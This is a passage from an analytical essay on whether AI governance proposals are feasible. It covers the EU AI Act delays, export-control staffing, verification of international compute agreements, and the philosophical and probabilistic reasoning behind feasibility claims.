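| Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| Marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |
| National "sandboxes", where firms can test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 12 months |

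The main official reason for postponing the high-risk rules was that the standards were late. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies should have the standards, specifications and guidelines before the rules apply. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, which covers the earlier deal between the European Parliament and Council, gives much the same reason.

There is less evidence about national authorities. Each member state has to designate bodies to enforce the Act, and when the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it cited the late establishment of these bodies as well as the late standards. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* says the new timetable gives both authorities and companies time to adapt. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, by Slovenia's regulator AKOS, says the amendments also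 clarify which supervisory authority is responsible for what, so the division of work had apparently been unclear. The late establishment of authorities probably contributed to the delay, but even authorities designated on time would have had no finished standards to apply, so the old date would probably still have been postponed.

The delay was also a political choice. The EU could have kept the old date and left companies to interpret the law themselves, and it presented the changes partly as a way to make compliance easier. Europe could not operate its high-risk rules as intended by August 2026, but this does not mean it can never operate them. The claim that it can do so by December 2027 is a forecast about the standards bodies' progress.

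### Staffing and delays at the export control bureau

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) matters to many AI proposals because it already controls chip exports and would be an obvious choice to take on new duties. Timura and Toussaint (2026), in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, describe it as a 500-person agency whose controls cover everything from commercial aircraft to semiconductors. They report that by January 2026 a series of longtime officials had left, new regulations had slowed and waits for sensitive licences had grown much longer.

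The average export licence took 38 days in 2023 and 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. A July 2026 letter to BIS, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), gives an average of 62 days for all of 2025. If BIS decided equal numbers of applications in each half of that year, the second-half average was about 48 days, faster than the first half but still slower than 2023. Such averages usually leave out undecided applications. The letter, which is very critical of the bureau's leadership, cites reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely, although the law gives it 90 days to resolve them or refer them to the president.

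Several sources say that BIS lost about a fifth of its staff, but they measure different things. The letter to BIS says that the whole Commerce Department lost roughly 20 per cent of its staff. Tom's Hardware gives a similar figure for BIS's licensing staff alone. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports staff turnover of nearly 20 per cent at BIS, which can include people whom BIS has since replaced. It also reports that the number of licences processed fell by about 25 per cent, leaving billions of dollars of exports waiting. In a survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, exporters said that reviews were taking longer and that it was harder to find out where an application stood (*Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*).

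The shortage has affected the rules themselves. S&P Global (2026) reported that in April 2026 BIS gave chip designers in allied countries eight more months to apply for approved status because it needed more time to process applications. A trade group whose members include every major chip designer has urged Congress to fund the bureau properly and backs a proposed $215 million budget increase.

More money might not be enough, because part of the problem is procedural. Licences to export AI chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia required matching investment in the United States, so officials had to negotiate each case individually, according to Tom's Hardware. Management may also be part of the problem. Sources told Maritime Professional that the bureau's leaders had failed to issue expected rules, discouraged contact with industry and pushed out experts.

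Some of the accusations are about decisions rather than capacity. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), former officials allege "chaos" and a failure to act on evidence of smuggling. *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips* (Robbins, Schmitz and Larson, 2026) reports that the department has also come under scrutiny for clearing Chinese companies to handle Nvidia chips despite the concerns of cabinet officials and intelligence agencies. If these accounts are right, the warnings reached the department and its leaders decided not to act on them, so more examiners would not have changed the outcome.

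The delays are therefore not a simple measure of what BIS can do. An agency can also move its effort from one task to another. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the Commerce Department was emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry. Still, BIS was slow at its existing work, and anyone who proposes a new duty for it, such as monitoring meters inside chips, should say who would do the job and what they would stop doing.

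### An inspectorate that does not exist yet

For an international agreement, there may be no existing agency to assess. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways for states to check each other's compliance with rules on large-scale AI. One uses security features inside chips. Two use devices attached from outside, one to tap the network between chips and the other to measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, staff who are interviewed, and national intelligence agencies. The study outlines a plausible answer to every implementation problem it identifies, and finds that states could eventually become confident in such checks if research on them succeeds.

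Baker and colleagues say that the field has yet to examine many implementation questions in detail, which makes feasibility hard to assess. Their own study examines such questions in more detail than most, but it does not cover which organisations should do the verifying. It drew on interviews with 18 experts, whose listed expertise covers computer security, hardware, machine learning, AI policy and international relations but does not include experience of running an inspectorate.

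Operating it would take a great deal of organizing. Rival states would need to vet the same devices and agree that they contain no hidden functions. They might need to build small computing centres that both sides can guard, to analyse sensitive records without leaking them. Workers would have to install sensors across existing data centres. Baker and colleagues also call for pilot programmes and for teams that try to defeat the proposed systems. Pilots seem especially valuable because they would test the staff and procedures together with the equipment.

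Methods that depend on people could start soonest. A whistleblower programme is relatively simple, has precedents and needs no complex technology. But its effectiveness is unclear, since it depends on how many people must take part in a violation and how loyal they are. The programme works largely through its organization, so better technology would not make up for a failure to protect an engineer from their own government.

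The size of the task also depends on whether the inspectors must enforce the rules themselves. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance with nuclear agreements but leaves enforcement to states, mainly by reporting apparent violations to the UN Security Council. An AI inspectorate on this model would need the authority to inspect and report, which is much less than the authority to shut a data centre, but it would depend on governments to act on its reports.

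### Seventy approvals

Even a well-designed scheme usually needs many separate decisions before it can start. In *Implementation* (1973), Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky counted 70 separate agreements that a federal job-creation programme in Oakland, California, needed. The programme began with money and wide support but achieved little of what it had promised.

If each agreement has probability *p*, and they are all independent, the probability of getting all *n* of them is *pⁿ*. With 70 agreements:

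- at 99 per cent each, 0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.49, so the programme succeeds about half the time;
- at 95 per cent each, 0.95⁷⁰ ≈ 0.03, so it succeeds about 3 per cent of the time.

If a scheme needs 14 independent approvals and each has a 95 per cent chance of being granted, the chance of getting them all is less than half. A new inspectorate could easily need more than 14, counting those for its budget, headquarters, security clearances, equipment contracts and access to each site, so it could fail even if nobody opposed it.

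Elinor Bowen replied in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox* (1982) that, in practice, officials who meet a refusal can usually try again, and approvals affect one another. If each approval has a 95 per cent chance at the first attempt and the same chance at a second, each succeeds 99.75 per cent of the time, and all 70 succeed about 84 per cent of the time. Once several important bodies have agreed, others tend to join them, and negotiators can settle many questions in one package. If the 70 approvals come in ten packages, each with a 95 per cent chance, the chance of getting them all is about 60 per cent.

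Bowen is right that the simple multiplication is a poor forecast, because government programmes would hardly ever start if it were accurate. But a second attempt doesn't always have the same chance as the first. A ministry that was too busy may agree next month, while one that objects on principle will probably refuse again. Retrying also takes time. Out of 70 approvals at 95 per cent, an average of 3.5 fail at the first attempt. If the approvals come one after another and each refusal adds three months, the programme starts about ten months late, which may be too late for a rule aimed at the next generation of AI models. The calculation is most useful as a reason to list the approvals a scheme needs and identify any that its sponsors could not seek twice.

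### What Executive Order 14110 showed

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It required developers to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10²⁶ operations. It set a similar requirement for computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, with network connections faster than 100 gigabits a second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

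Ansari argues that the order nonetheless set an important precedent by showing that governments can administer reporting rules based on compute and that reporting by cloud companies works in practice, although nobody had tested whether the reports would be accurate if companies tried to deceive.

This argument has some merit. The order named a responsible department and used a threshold that developers could calculate from their own records. BIS surveyed developers in 2024, so the government did more than announce a duty. This example is evidence against the claim that a government couldn't define such a rule or find someone to receive the answers.

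But administering a rule involves more than that. In September 2024, BIS proposed regulations requiring quarterly reports, but it had not made them final when the order ended. A related requirement for cloud companies to identify their foreign customers also got no further than a proposed rule, so the claim about cloud companies has especially weak support. Few models, if any, had crossed the main threshold by January 2025, so officials never had to show that they could handle many reports. There seems to be no public record of how complete the answers were or whether anyone checked them. Ansari observes that the United States, the EU and Britain all relied on companies' own figures for compute and had no independent technical way to verify them.

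An order is weak evidence that agencies will carry it out, as the incomplete federal AI inventories showed, so Ansari's conclusion is too strong. The order is good evidence that the Commerce Department could get some answers from a small number of mostly willing developers within about a year, but little evidence that the department could run a complete and accurate reporting system year after year, even if no one tried to cheat. The revocation doesn't show that the department couldn't do so, because a new president ended the scheme before it was operating routinely.

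## Whether governments and firms would adopt it

A president needs nobody else's consent to issue or revoke an executive order. This made Executive Order 14110 easy for President Biden to adopt, but it also let President Trump revoke it on the day he took office, less than fifteen months later.

A proposal's political feasibility depends on who must consent to it, what they must consent to, and how long they must keep consenting. In the United States, all three vary with the proposal's legal form.

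| Form | Who must agree to it | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| A company's voluntary commitment | The firm's leaders | The same leaders or their successors, at any time |
| Executive order | The president | Any later president |
| Statute | Both chambers of Congress, usually including 60 of the 100 senators, and the president | A later Congress and president, by the same route |
| Treaty | The president, two-thirds of the senators voting, and the other governments | In practice, a later president or any of the other governments |

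Courts can also strike down an order or a statute, and Congress can leave either without money.

A government may reject one bill and accept a similar one. In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53 that would have required outside audits and a way to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it but signed SB 53 a year later. In 2024, the answer to whether California would regulate frontier models therefore depended on which duties the law would impose.

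A proposal's chance of being adopted can also differ from its chance of lasting. The Senate's sixty-vote threshold makes US statutes hard to pass but also hard to repeal. Suppose an executive order has a 60 per cent chance of being adopted and, if adopted, a 25 per cent chance of lasting five years, while a statute has a 20 per cent chance of passing and, if passed, a 90 per cent chance of lasting that long. The order is three times as likely to be adopted, but the statute is more likely to be adopted and then last five years, at 18 per cent against 15.

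Once in force, a rule can change the politics around it. Lawford-Smith credits the philosopher G. A. Cohen with suggesting that the crucial question is whether we can change institutions in a way that changes people. A licensing law would create auditors whose income depends on it and licensed firms that may not want unlicensed competitors. It might equally give some firms a shared grievance. Counting today's votes can't show whether the law's supporters or its opponents would be stronger in five years.

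### Could but will not

Many proposals fail only because somebody who could adopt them refuses. Philosophers disagree about whether that makes a proposal infeasible. The argument that it does usually relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can":

1. A government has no duty to do what it cannot do.
2. This government will never adopt the rule.
3. What a government will never do, it cannot do.
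4. So this government has no duty to adopt the rule.

Estlund (2020), in *Precis of Utopophobia*, accepts the first premise for the sake of argument but rejects the third. For example, Estlund could easily dance like a chicken during a lecture, but is not going to. Spiekermann, in *Political Feasibility is Political*, thinks invoking the principle at all is misguided because it makes a political obstacle look like a conceptual one.

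A critic can replace the third premise with the stronger claim that the government cannot bring itself to adopt the rule. In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, Estlund (2011) answers with a definition much like Brennan and Southwood's, that people can do something if they would tend to succeed if they tried and didn't give up. In his example, Bill dumps his household rubbish by the roadside because he is too selfish to deal with it properly. He would succeed if he tried, so his selfishness doesn't excuse him, and it wouldn't excuse him even if everyone else were selfish in the same way. Estlund adds that if human nature made people somewhat cruel, nobody would conclude that cruelty was permissible.

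The definition is the most disputed part. Wiens (2015) challenges Estlund's account of ability, and Estlund (2015), in *Reply to Wiens*, defends it. Southwood argues that Estlund's objection fails but points to a better way of reaching a similar conclusion. An example from *The Concept of Feasibility* shows the difficulty. Someone with a pathological fear of heights would get across a 500-metre chasm if they walked along a plank, yet few people would call the crossing feasible for them. Estlund treats phobias, addictions and compulsions as a separate category and admits that its boundary is vague.

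For a government, it is often easier to tell whether it is unable or unwilling to act. A prime minister is unable to pass a licensing bill if the coalition would collapse before the vote, and unwilling if they have the votes but dislike the bill.

Even if Estlund is right, the argument gives little help to anyone drafting a bill. Estlund uses it to defend principles of justice and expressly doesn't extend it to practical proposals, calling any institutional proposal "worthless" if it ignores how people will actually behave. A case Estlund borrows from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter shows why. Professor Procrastinate ought to accept a book review and write it, but will never write it, so perhaps the professor ought not to accept. In the same way, a government that ought to sign an AI treaty and obey it, but would cheat, might do less harm by staying out. Estlund's argument would show that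 the government has no excuse, but it wouldn't settle whether other states should spend three years negotiating with that government.

Blame is also harder to assign when two parties both refuse to act. Estlund imagines a patient who needs one surgeon to cut and another to stitch, but each surgeon will go golfing regardless of what the other does. Cutting without stitching would make the patient's death agonising, so neither surgeon ought to act alone, but the patient still seems to have a complaint against somebody. Estlund's solution is a requirement that applies to the two actions together but is not a duty of either surgeon. Two governments that each refuse to limit AI development while the other continues may be in a similar position, provided that a limit by only one of them would make things worse.

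Juha Räikkä avoids much of this dispute by holding, as Lawford-Smith reports, that a political theory can be feasible even if nobody has the political will to carry it out. This distinction is sensible, and it means that showing a proposal is politically infeasible doesn't settle whether anyone ought to adopt it.

### Who is speaking

In 1988 Nigel Lawson, the British chancellor, cut the top rate of income tax from 60 to 40 per cent. One defence of the cut was that talented people produce more at the lower rate, which benefits the worst-off. Cohen (1991), in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, doesn't dispute the facts but objects to the argument when the talented rich make it themselves, because they make its factual premise true. The worst-off gain from the incentive only because the rich would choose to produce less without it. *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (1)* (2009),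 a discussion of Cohen's later work, sums up the complaint as a charge of blackmail.

Räikkä later made a similar point about feasibility claims. Nurses who say that the government must raise their pay because they will otherwise emigrate are predicting their own choice. Lawford-Smith (2014), in *Juha Räikkä, Social Justice in Practice*, agrees that people cannot use infeasibility as an excuse when their own actions cause it, and calls such excuses threats in disguise. But nurses in general aren't a single agent unless a cohesive union acts for them, so no individual nurse decides whether nurses emigrate. Lawford-Smith also points out that most feasibility claims come from advisers, analysts and officials, who are predicting what other people will do.

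In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would try to comply with the EU's AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Two days later he said that it had no plans to leave. OpenAI is a single organization with one chief executive, so it can decide whether to comply with rules its engineers are able to meet. If they were unable to meet the AI Act's rules, Altman was describing a technical limit. If they were able to but the company didn't want to accept what compliance would involve, he was announcing a choice, and European legislators could reasonably treat his statement as an opening position in a negotiation.

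For an adviser, somebody else's predictable refusal is a fact like any other. In Lawford-Smith's example, it is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to lift North Korea's restrictions on emigration, but not very feasible for Australia to take in North Koreans, because Kim would have to lift those restrictions. *Making sense of feasibility constraints. An agent-centered account* (2024) calls other people's unwillingness "Rubber Walls", to distinguish it from laws of nature, shortages of resources and limits on the agent's own abilities. The name seems apt, because other people's refusals sometimes give way under pressure.

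Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, explains why both sides of the dispute can be right. People use feasibility claims for several purposes, including allocating blame and predicting events. Suppose campaigners against capital punishment know that voters will respond to arguments about its cost but not about human dignity. It is feasible for the voters to respond to dignity, so one may blame them if they don't. But the campaigners can't feasibly persuade them that way, so it makes sense to campaign on cost. Carey's view fits political feasibility well, as long as nobody treats a prediction of what someone will do as an excuse for doing it.

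Suppose someone tells a summit that limits on AI training are infeasible because the US government will never accept inspectors. A speaker who represents the US administration is announcing a decision, and the other delegates can ask for the reasons behind it. An analyst from a Dutch university who said the same thing would be making a forecast, and the delegates could ask for evidence.

Southwood argues in *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness* that feasibility claims settle which actions are worth deliberating about. If an action is infeasible for us, it is a mistake even to decide against it, because there was nothing to decide. A government that has considered inspections and rejected them has therefore treated them as feasible. It can defend the rejection on the merits, but it can't cite the rejection as proof that inspections were infeasible.

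An agent can sensibly predict its own unwillingness in one case. Carey notes that people who know they are weak-willed, or often change their minds, may do well to plan for it. A government is in this position whenever an election is coming, because an administration that supports a reporting rule can expect that its successor may not. That is a good reason to seek a statute even when an order would be quicker.

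### Estimating whether they would agree

Since at least the late 1960s, policy analysts have written about how to predict whether a policy will be adopted. In *Political Feasibility and Policy Analysis* (1972), Arnold Meltsner advised analysts to list the people and organisations with a stake in a policy, each one's goals, beliefs and resources, and where the decisions will take place. The analyst then writes scenarios of how they might bargain. For a US licensing bill, the list would include committee chairs, the White House, the largest developers, smaller developers who fear the cost, and state governments that want to keep their own laws. It would show, for instance, that Congress could offer developers relief from state laws, and that the states would resist this.

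Giandomenico Majone, in *On the Notion of Political Feasibility* (1975), looked instead for constraints, such as limited political resources, limits on how a policy may distribute costs and benefits, and the rules of the institutions that must approve it. An analyst can use Meltsner's method to find who might be persuaded, and Majone's to check whether persuading them would remove the obstacle. If a bill has 55 supporters in the Senate and needs 60, a rise in public support helps it pass only if it wins over five more senators or leads to a change in the rule.

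Both methods need evidence, and in AI policy it mostly comes from polls, votes, stated positions and forecasts.

Polls in 2026 consistently found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported 63 per cent in February, with only 2 per cent answering "too slowly". YouGov (2026) found 71 per cent in early May and, a few weeks later, majorities among Democrats (71 per cent), Republicans (66 per cent) and independents (59 per cent). AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* reported 64 per cent in October. Since several pollsters got similar answers over eight months, the result is unlikely to be an accident of wording. It is good evidence that a politician could call for slower development without offending most voters.

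Public support for caution about AI is weak evidence that any particular rule would pass. In a Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to rapid advancement, but they split almost evenly over who should oversee AI, with 28 per cent choosing the technology industry itself, 26 per cent state governments and 24 per cent Congress. A senator who wanted to follow public opinion could not tell from this poll whether to vote for a federal licensing office.

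Poll questions about the speed of AI development don't mention a price. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports a Politico poll in which 37 per cent of people would support a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23 per cent if it added $5 a month to their energy bills, and to 12 per cent if it added $50. That poll asked about building AI infrastructure, but support for restricting AI could also shrink if the question included a cost. Polls of Americans also don't show whether the Chinese government would sign a treaty, and questions about speed don't measure how many people would change their vote over AI.

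Votes are firmer evidence because legislators have to commit themselves, but a vote applies only to the text in front of them. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban until a compromise over it collapsed, voted to remove it. Within a year, Obernolte and Trahan had drafted a bill that would block state laws for three years, so the 99 votes did not reflect settled opposition to overriding the states. Voting records also omit proposals that party leaders never brought to the floor, including most of the ambitious ones.

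Stated positions cover more proposals, but they are easy to take and often part of a negotiation. A firm may exaggerate its opposition to win a concession, or praise regulation in general while lobbying against each bill. Positions can also change quickly, as several laboratory leaders' positions on slowing AI development did in 2026. Stated positions are most informative when they go against the speaker's interest, or when the speaker has already spent money on them.

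A forecast combines all this into one probability, which hides where the difficulty lies. If nobody can adopt a rule without attempting to, then:

P(adoption) = P(attempt) × P(adoption | attempt)

A 5 per cent forecast for an AI treaty could mean that governments will almost certainly negotiate but almost certainly fail, which would be a reason to redesign the treaty. It could also mean that they have no intention of negotiating but would probably succeed if they tried, which would be a reason to campaign for talks. Carey makes the related point that planners need to know both the probability of an attempt and the probability of success given an attempt. A forecast that gives both numbers is therefore much more useful than one that gives only their product.

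Forecasters also need comparable cases, and an international limit on AI has few. Carey observes that people sometimes call a proposal feasible because it resembles something that has worked elsewhere, and that such precedents can be a reason to predict success. A state reporting law now has several precedents. Forecasters assessing treaty limits on computing have to use arms control agreements as precedents, and they can reasonably disagree about how similar the two are.

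### Feasibility against usefulness

A familiar argument on AI safety forums is that proposals trade feasibility against usefulness. Feasibility here means how likely a proposal is to take effect, and usefulness means how much it would reduce the risk of catastrophe if it did. One hypothetical standard requires outsiders to audit an AI laboratory every quarter and bars the laboratory from starting a large training run without strong evidence that the run is safe. Another requires the laboratory to audit itself and report anything it considers dangerous. The laboratory is more likely to accept the second standard because it is less burdensome, but that standard does less to reduce risk.

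Taking the chance of adoption into account can still favour a strict standard. Suppose the strict standard has a 10 per cent chance of adoption and would do 60 units of good, while the lax one has a 60 per cent chance and would do 5. The expected good is 6 units for the strict standard and 3 for the lax one.

Advocates could also pursue the lax standard first and the strict one afterwards. If the laboratory would not consider the strict standard after adopting the lax one, the strict one has a chance only in the 40 per cent of cases where the lax one is not adopted. The expected total is then 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 6 = 5.4, which is worse than pursuing only the strict standard. If adopting the lax standard does not affect the strict one's chances, and the strict one would replace it, the total is 8.7. The choice between gradual and ambitious proposals therefore depends heavily on whether small reforms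 reduce the demand for large ones, which cannot be determined from each standard's separate probability of adoption.

The trade-off has exceptions. Better computer security protects both the public and a laboratory's own secrets, so even a selfish laboratory has a reason to want it. The trade-off is also less reliable for laws than for voluntary standards, because legislators don't pay for compliance themselves and may prefer a strict rule that voters like, although they will hear from the companies that do pay.

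The definition of feasibility causes more trouble because it counts everyone's unwillingness, including the decision-maker's. In the example, the laboratory chooses between the two standards. An outside campaigner has to plan around the laboratory's reluctance to accept quarterly audits, but if its own executives call the strict standard "less feasible", they are only reporting that they would rather not adopt it. The likelihood of implementation also falls when the audits are technically difficult or there are too few auditors, so a low number doesn't show that anyone has refused.

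### Predictions that help cause refusal

Suppose a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate. Thirty-five senators will vote for it whatever happens and 35 will vote against it. The other 30 like it but will vote for it only if they expect it to pass, because they don't want to anger donors over a bill that fails. If a respected forecaster says the bill will fail, it gets 35 votes and fails. If the forecaster says it will pass, it gets 65 and passes. Either forecast would be accurate, and the senators' opinions of the bill are the same in both cases.

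Real predictions can work this way whenever one party's consent depends on what it expects from the others. For example, a firm might be willing to accept audits if its competitors did. The expectations of those drafting an agreement can have a similar effect. Lawford-Smith notes that if I expect you not to do your part in a joint project, I will arrange to manage without you, leaving you no part to do. Diplomats who assume that China would reject an AI agreement may write one for allies only, leaving China no agreement to accept.

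There is less evidence about how often this happens. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* describes an American public that is anxious about AI but regards its expansion as almost inevitable. People who think this way might not bother to ask for a rule they want, but the polls don't show that the belief keeps anyone from acting. A pessimistic forecast can also spur complacent supporters to act. And many refusals have nothing to do with expectations. A chipmaker that would lose a tenth of its sales under a rule will oppose it whether or not it looks likely to pass.

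An analyst can separate the two kinds of refusal by asking whether a party would still refuse if it were confident that everyone else would agree. The chipmaker would still refuse, but the 30 senators would not. In cases like the senators', the analyst should report that the bill could pass or fail depending on what each party expects the others to do. Saying only that "the bill will fail" leaves out the possibility that it passes and may contribute to its failure.

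Which conditions to hold fixed also depends on what the reader of a prediction is trying to do. In the participatory democracy example from *The Concept of Feasibility*, a small party deciding whether to assemble a parliamentary coalition this year should take public opinion as fixed. If it is deciding whether to spend a decade changing public opinion, it should treat current opinion as only a starting point. Carey warns that overly pessimistic predictions can steer people towards less valuable outcomes, which may close off better ones later. An estimate that Congress would reject licensing this year helps a lobbyist choose which bill to support now, but it is a poor reason for a research institute to stop designing a licensing scheme that Congress might want after a serious accident.

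## Whether the three questions can be answered separately

One objection to dividing feasibility into technical, organizational and political questions is that nobody can answer one of them without assuming answers to the other two. For example, Congress might want a licensing scheme after an accident, but only if somebody has already designed one that works, and a chipmaker might design the meters for it only if Congress looks likely to require them. If this objection is right, an engineer who claims to leave politics aside is still making political assumptions without stating them.

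### What states will sign depends on what they can check

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on how well the states involved can verify compliance. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, published the study in July 2025. They reason from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but each does better by cheating if the other can't tell. When states can detect cheating quickly and respond to it, keeping an agreement can become the better choice.

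The history of arms control gives this some support. States did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until negotiators had worked out how to verify it, which took decades. However, the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to seriously threaten their security. Verification therefore seems to matter most when a state could gain a lot by cheating, and Harack and colleagues think AI may well be such a case. This evidence is limited, because the chemical convention opened for signature in 1993, just after the Cold War ended, and better relations between the powers may explain part of its success.

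The study covers five families of agreement. States could transfer knowledge, transfer resources, pool resources, prepare for emergencies, or regulate how people develop and use AI. Harack and colleagues judge whether states could verify an example or two from each:

| Example | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
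| Sharing AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pooling resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to emergencies in computer systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Four deliberately pessimistic assumptions make the problem hard. The first two are about technology. Developers can spread a training run over many sites with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. Algorithms may also improve quickly, so that a given amount of computing power produces much more capable models. The other two assumptions are about politics: armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and future treaties may have to regulate even that work in detail. A scheme that works under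 these conditions should also work under easier ones.

The study has three main findings. States could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, and with serious effort could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years. Detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive fields, especially weapons, face both technical and political barriers that will probably persist. Research and policy decisions made now can improve the prospects for later agreements by reducing their costs and the security risks of inspection.

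The proposed scheme for data centres uses cryptographic commitments, which are short strings that fix what a piece of data was without revealing it. As an operator's chips train or run a model, hardware produces these strings for the other side to keep. The operator later submits the underlying data to a second data centre, in a neutral place, which both sides have inspected and continue to monitor. Software there checks that the data match the strings, so the operator can't substitute less incriminating data. It then tests whether the work broke any rules, and only the result leaves the building. The strings could come from security features that some leading chips already have, or from new devices attached to the network.

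Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could cover a few important data centres in about a year, and that a more robust system would take one to three years of intense work. They also say it isn't yet clear whether anyone can build the neutral data centre. The scheme alone can't verify work in which an AI uses outside tools such as the internet, as AI agents routinely do. The "yes" for data centres in the last column is therefore a forecast that engineers will solve some hard problems.

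### What engineers must build depends on politics

The forecast also depends on politics. Harack and colleagues say that without the political will to create and install the equipment, AI computations will remain largely unverifiable. This looks circular, because states won't sign an agreement until they can check each other's compliance, and they may not pay for the equipment until they expect to sign.

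Technical work can start before a treaty is politically feasible, as it did in nuclear arms control. Engineers worked on verification at significant scale for many years before governments used the results in agreements such as the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles. Paying for research takes much less political will than signing a treaty. A government that would refuse foreign inspectors today can still fund a prototype, which may change what the government would accept later.

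Access to data centres is a political concession that would also make the engineering easier. Scher and Thiergart argued that access can often replace technology, and the Oxford study gives an example. A new verification feature inside leading AI chips would take years to arrive, and rivals would find it hard to trust because nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. But if inspectors can enter a data centre and monitor its equipment, engineers can put the verification devices in the network instead. These devices can use older, simpler chips that both sides can check, and Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install them in as little as several months. Nobody has yet deployed such a system at scale, so that estimate is uncertain.

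The hardware in turn affects how many inspectors an agreement needs. There are already millions of AI chips, too many for inspectors to examine fully at short intervals. Suppose, for illustration, that an inspector can check 100 chips a day and works 220 days a year. Checking a million chips once a year would take about 45 inspectors, while checking them every month would take about 545. If seals and sensors reliably showed tampering, 45 inspectors might be enough. After a first full inspection, they would return only for repairs, random checks and suspicions raised by the other side.

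A political refusal can create new engineering problems. Armed forces don't want their rivals to know where their chips are. In what they call a highly speculative idea, Harack and colleagues suggest sealing a small data centre inside a shipping container. Both sides would inspect the container at a shared facility, and the owner would then move it to a secret location while sensors inside kept reporting that nobody had tampered with it. Engineers would have to keep the sensors from revealing the location. For example, a rival could cause an electromagnetic pulse or a minor earthquake and work out the container's location from when the event appeared in the readings. Shielding and less precise sensors might help. Repairs would also become harder, because the owner might have to bring the container back for inspection each time.

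Negotiations over control can change the design too. Suppose chips run only with a digital licence that somebody must keep renewing. If the state that owns the chips issues the licences, with its rival watching, it can leave the agreement and keep using the chips. If the rival issues them, the owner has more to lose by leaving, but the rival can disable hardware it doesn't own. The two could share control with other states, but if every party has to approve each licence, any one of them can block it. Domestic politics can also change the design, as amendments to the Chip Security Act, a US bill on tracking exported chips, have shown.

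### One proposal, three percentages

A calculation with invented numbers shows what dependence does to a feasibility estimate. Suppose two states are considering a treaty that relies on a new metering system, and a well-informed analyst believes the following:

- There is an 80 per cent chance that engineers will get the system to work in time.
- If it works, there is a 50 per cent chance that an inspectorate will be able to operate it.
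- There is a 30 per cent chance that the states will adopt the treaty, regardless of how the engineering and staffing turn out.

The chance that the states adopt the treaty and have a working system with an inspectorate able to run it is:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.12

An engineer could call the treaty 80 per cent feasible, a diplomat 30 per cent and a planner 12 per cent, even if all three held exactly the same beliefs about it. Someone who read the three figures in different articles might wrongly conclude that the experts disagreed wildly.

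Now suppose that the states' decision does depend on the system. If they see it working, with trained staff, the chance of adoption rises to 60 per cent. Otherwise it stays at 30 per cent. The chance of complete success becomes:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

Success is twice as likely, although the estimates for engineering and staffing haven't changed.

It would be a mistake to ask three experts for separate estimates and multiply them. There is a 40 per cent chance that the system works and has a capable inspectorate, so the overall chance of adoption is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.42. Multiplying 0.8, 0.5 and 0.42 gives about 17 per cent, which is too low. The third expert has to estimate how likely adoption is *if* the system works and the inspectorate can run it. In symbols, with W for a working system, O for an inspectorate able to operate it and A for adoption:

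P(W and O and A) = P(W) × P(O | W) × P(A | W and O)

This equation holds however strongly the three kinds of feasibility depend on one another. The 42 per cent chance of adoption includes an 18 per cent chance that the states adopt a treaty whose system doesn't work or that nobody can operate, and the equation leaves that part out.

If politics affects the engineering, the analyst can add an earlier step to the calculation. Suppose the 80 per cent applies only if governments fund the research, the system can't succeed without that funding, and there is an even chance that they will provide it. The chance of success then falls from 24 to 12 per cent. Putting the events in chronological order removes the apparent circularity, because governments decide whether to fund the research before they decide whether to sign.

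### Other ways to divide the subject

Other ways of dividing feasibility might handle the dependence between the questions better, but adding a separate score for economic feasibility, as is common, would probably count the same expense twice. Cost already affects all three questions, since it limits which meters engineers can use and how many inspectors an agency can hire, and affects how hard firms will fight the rule.

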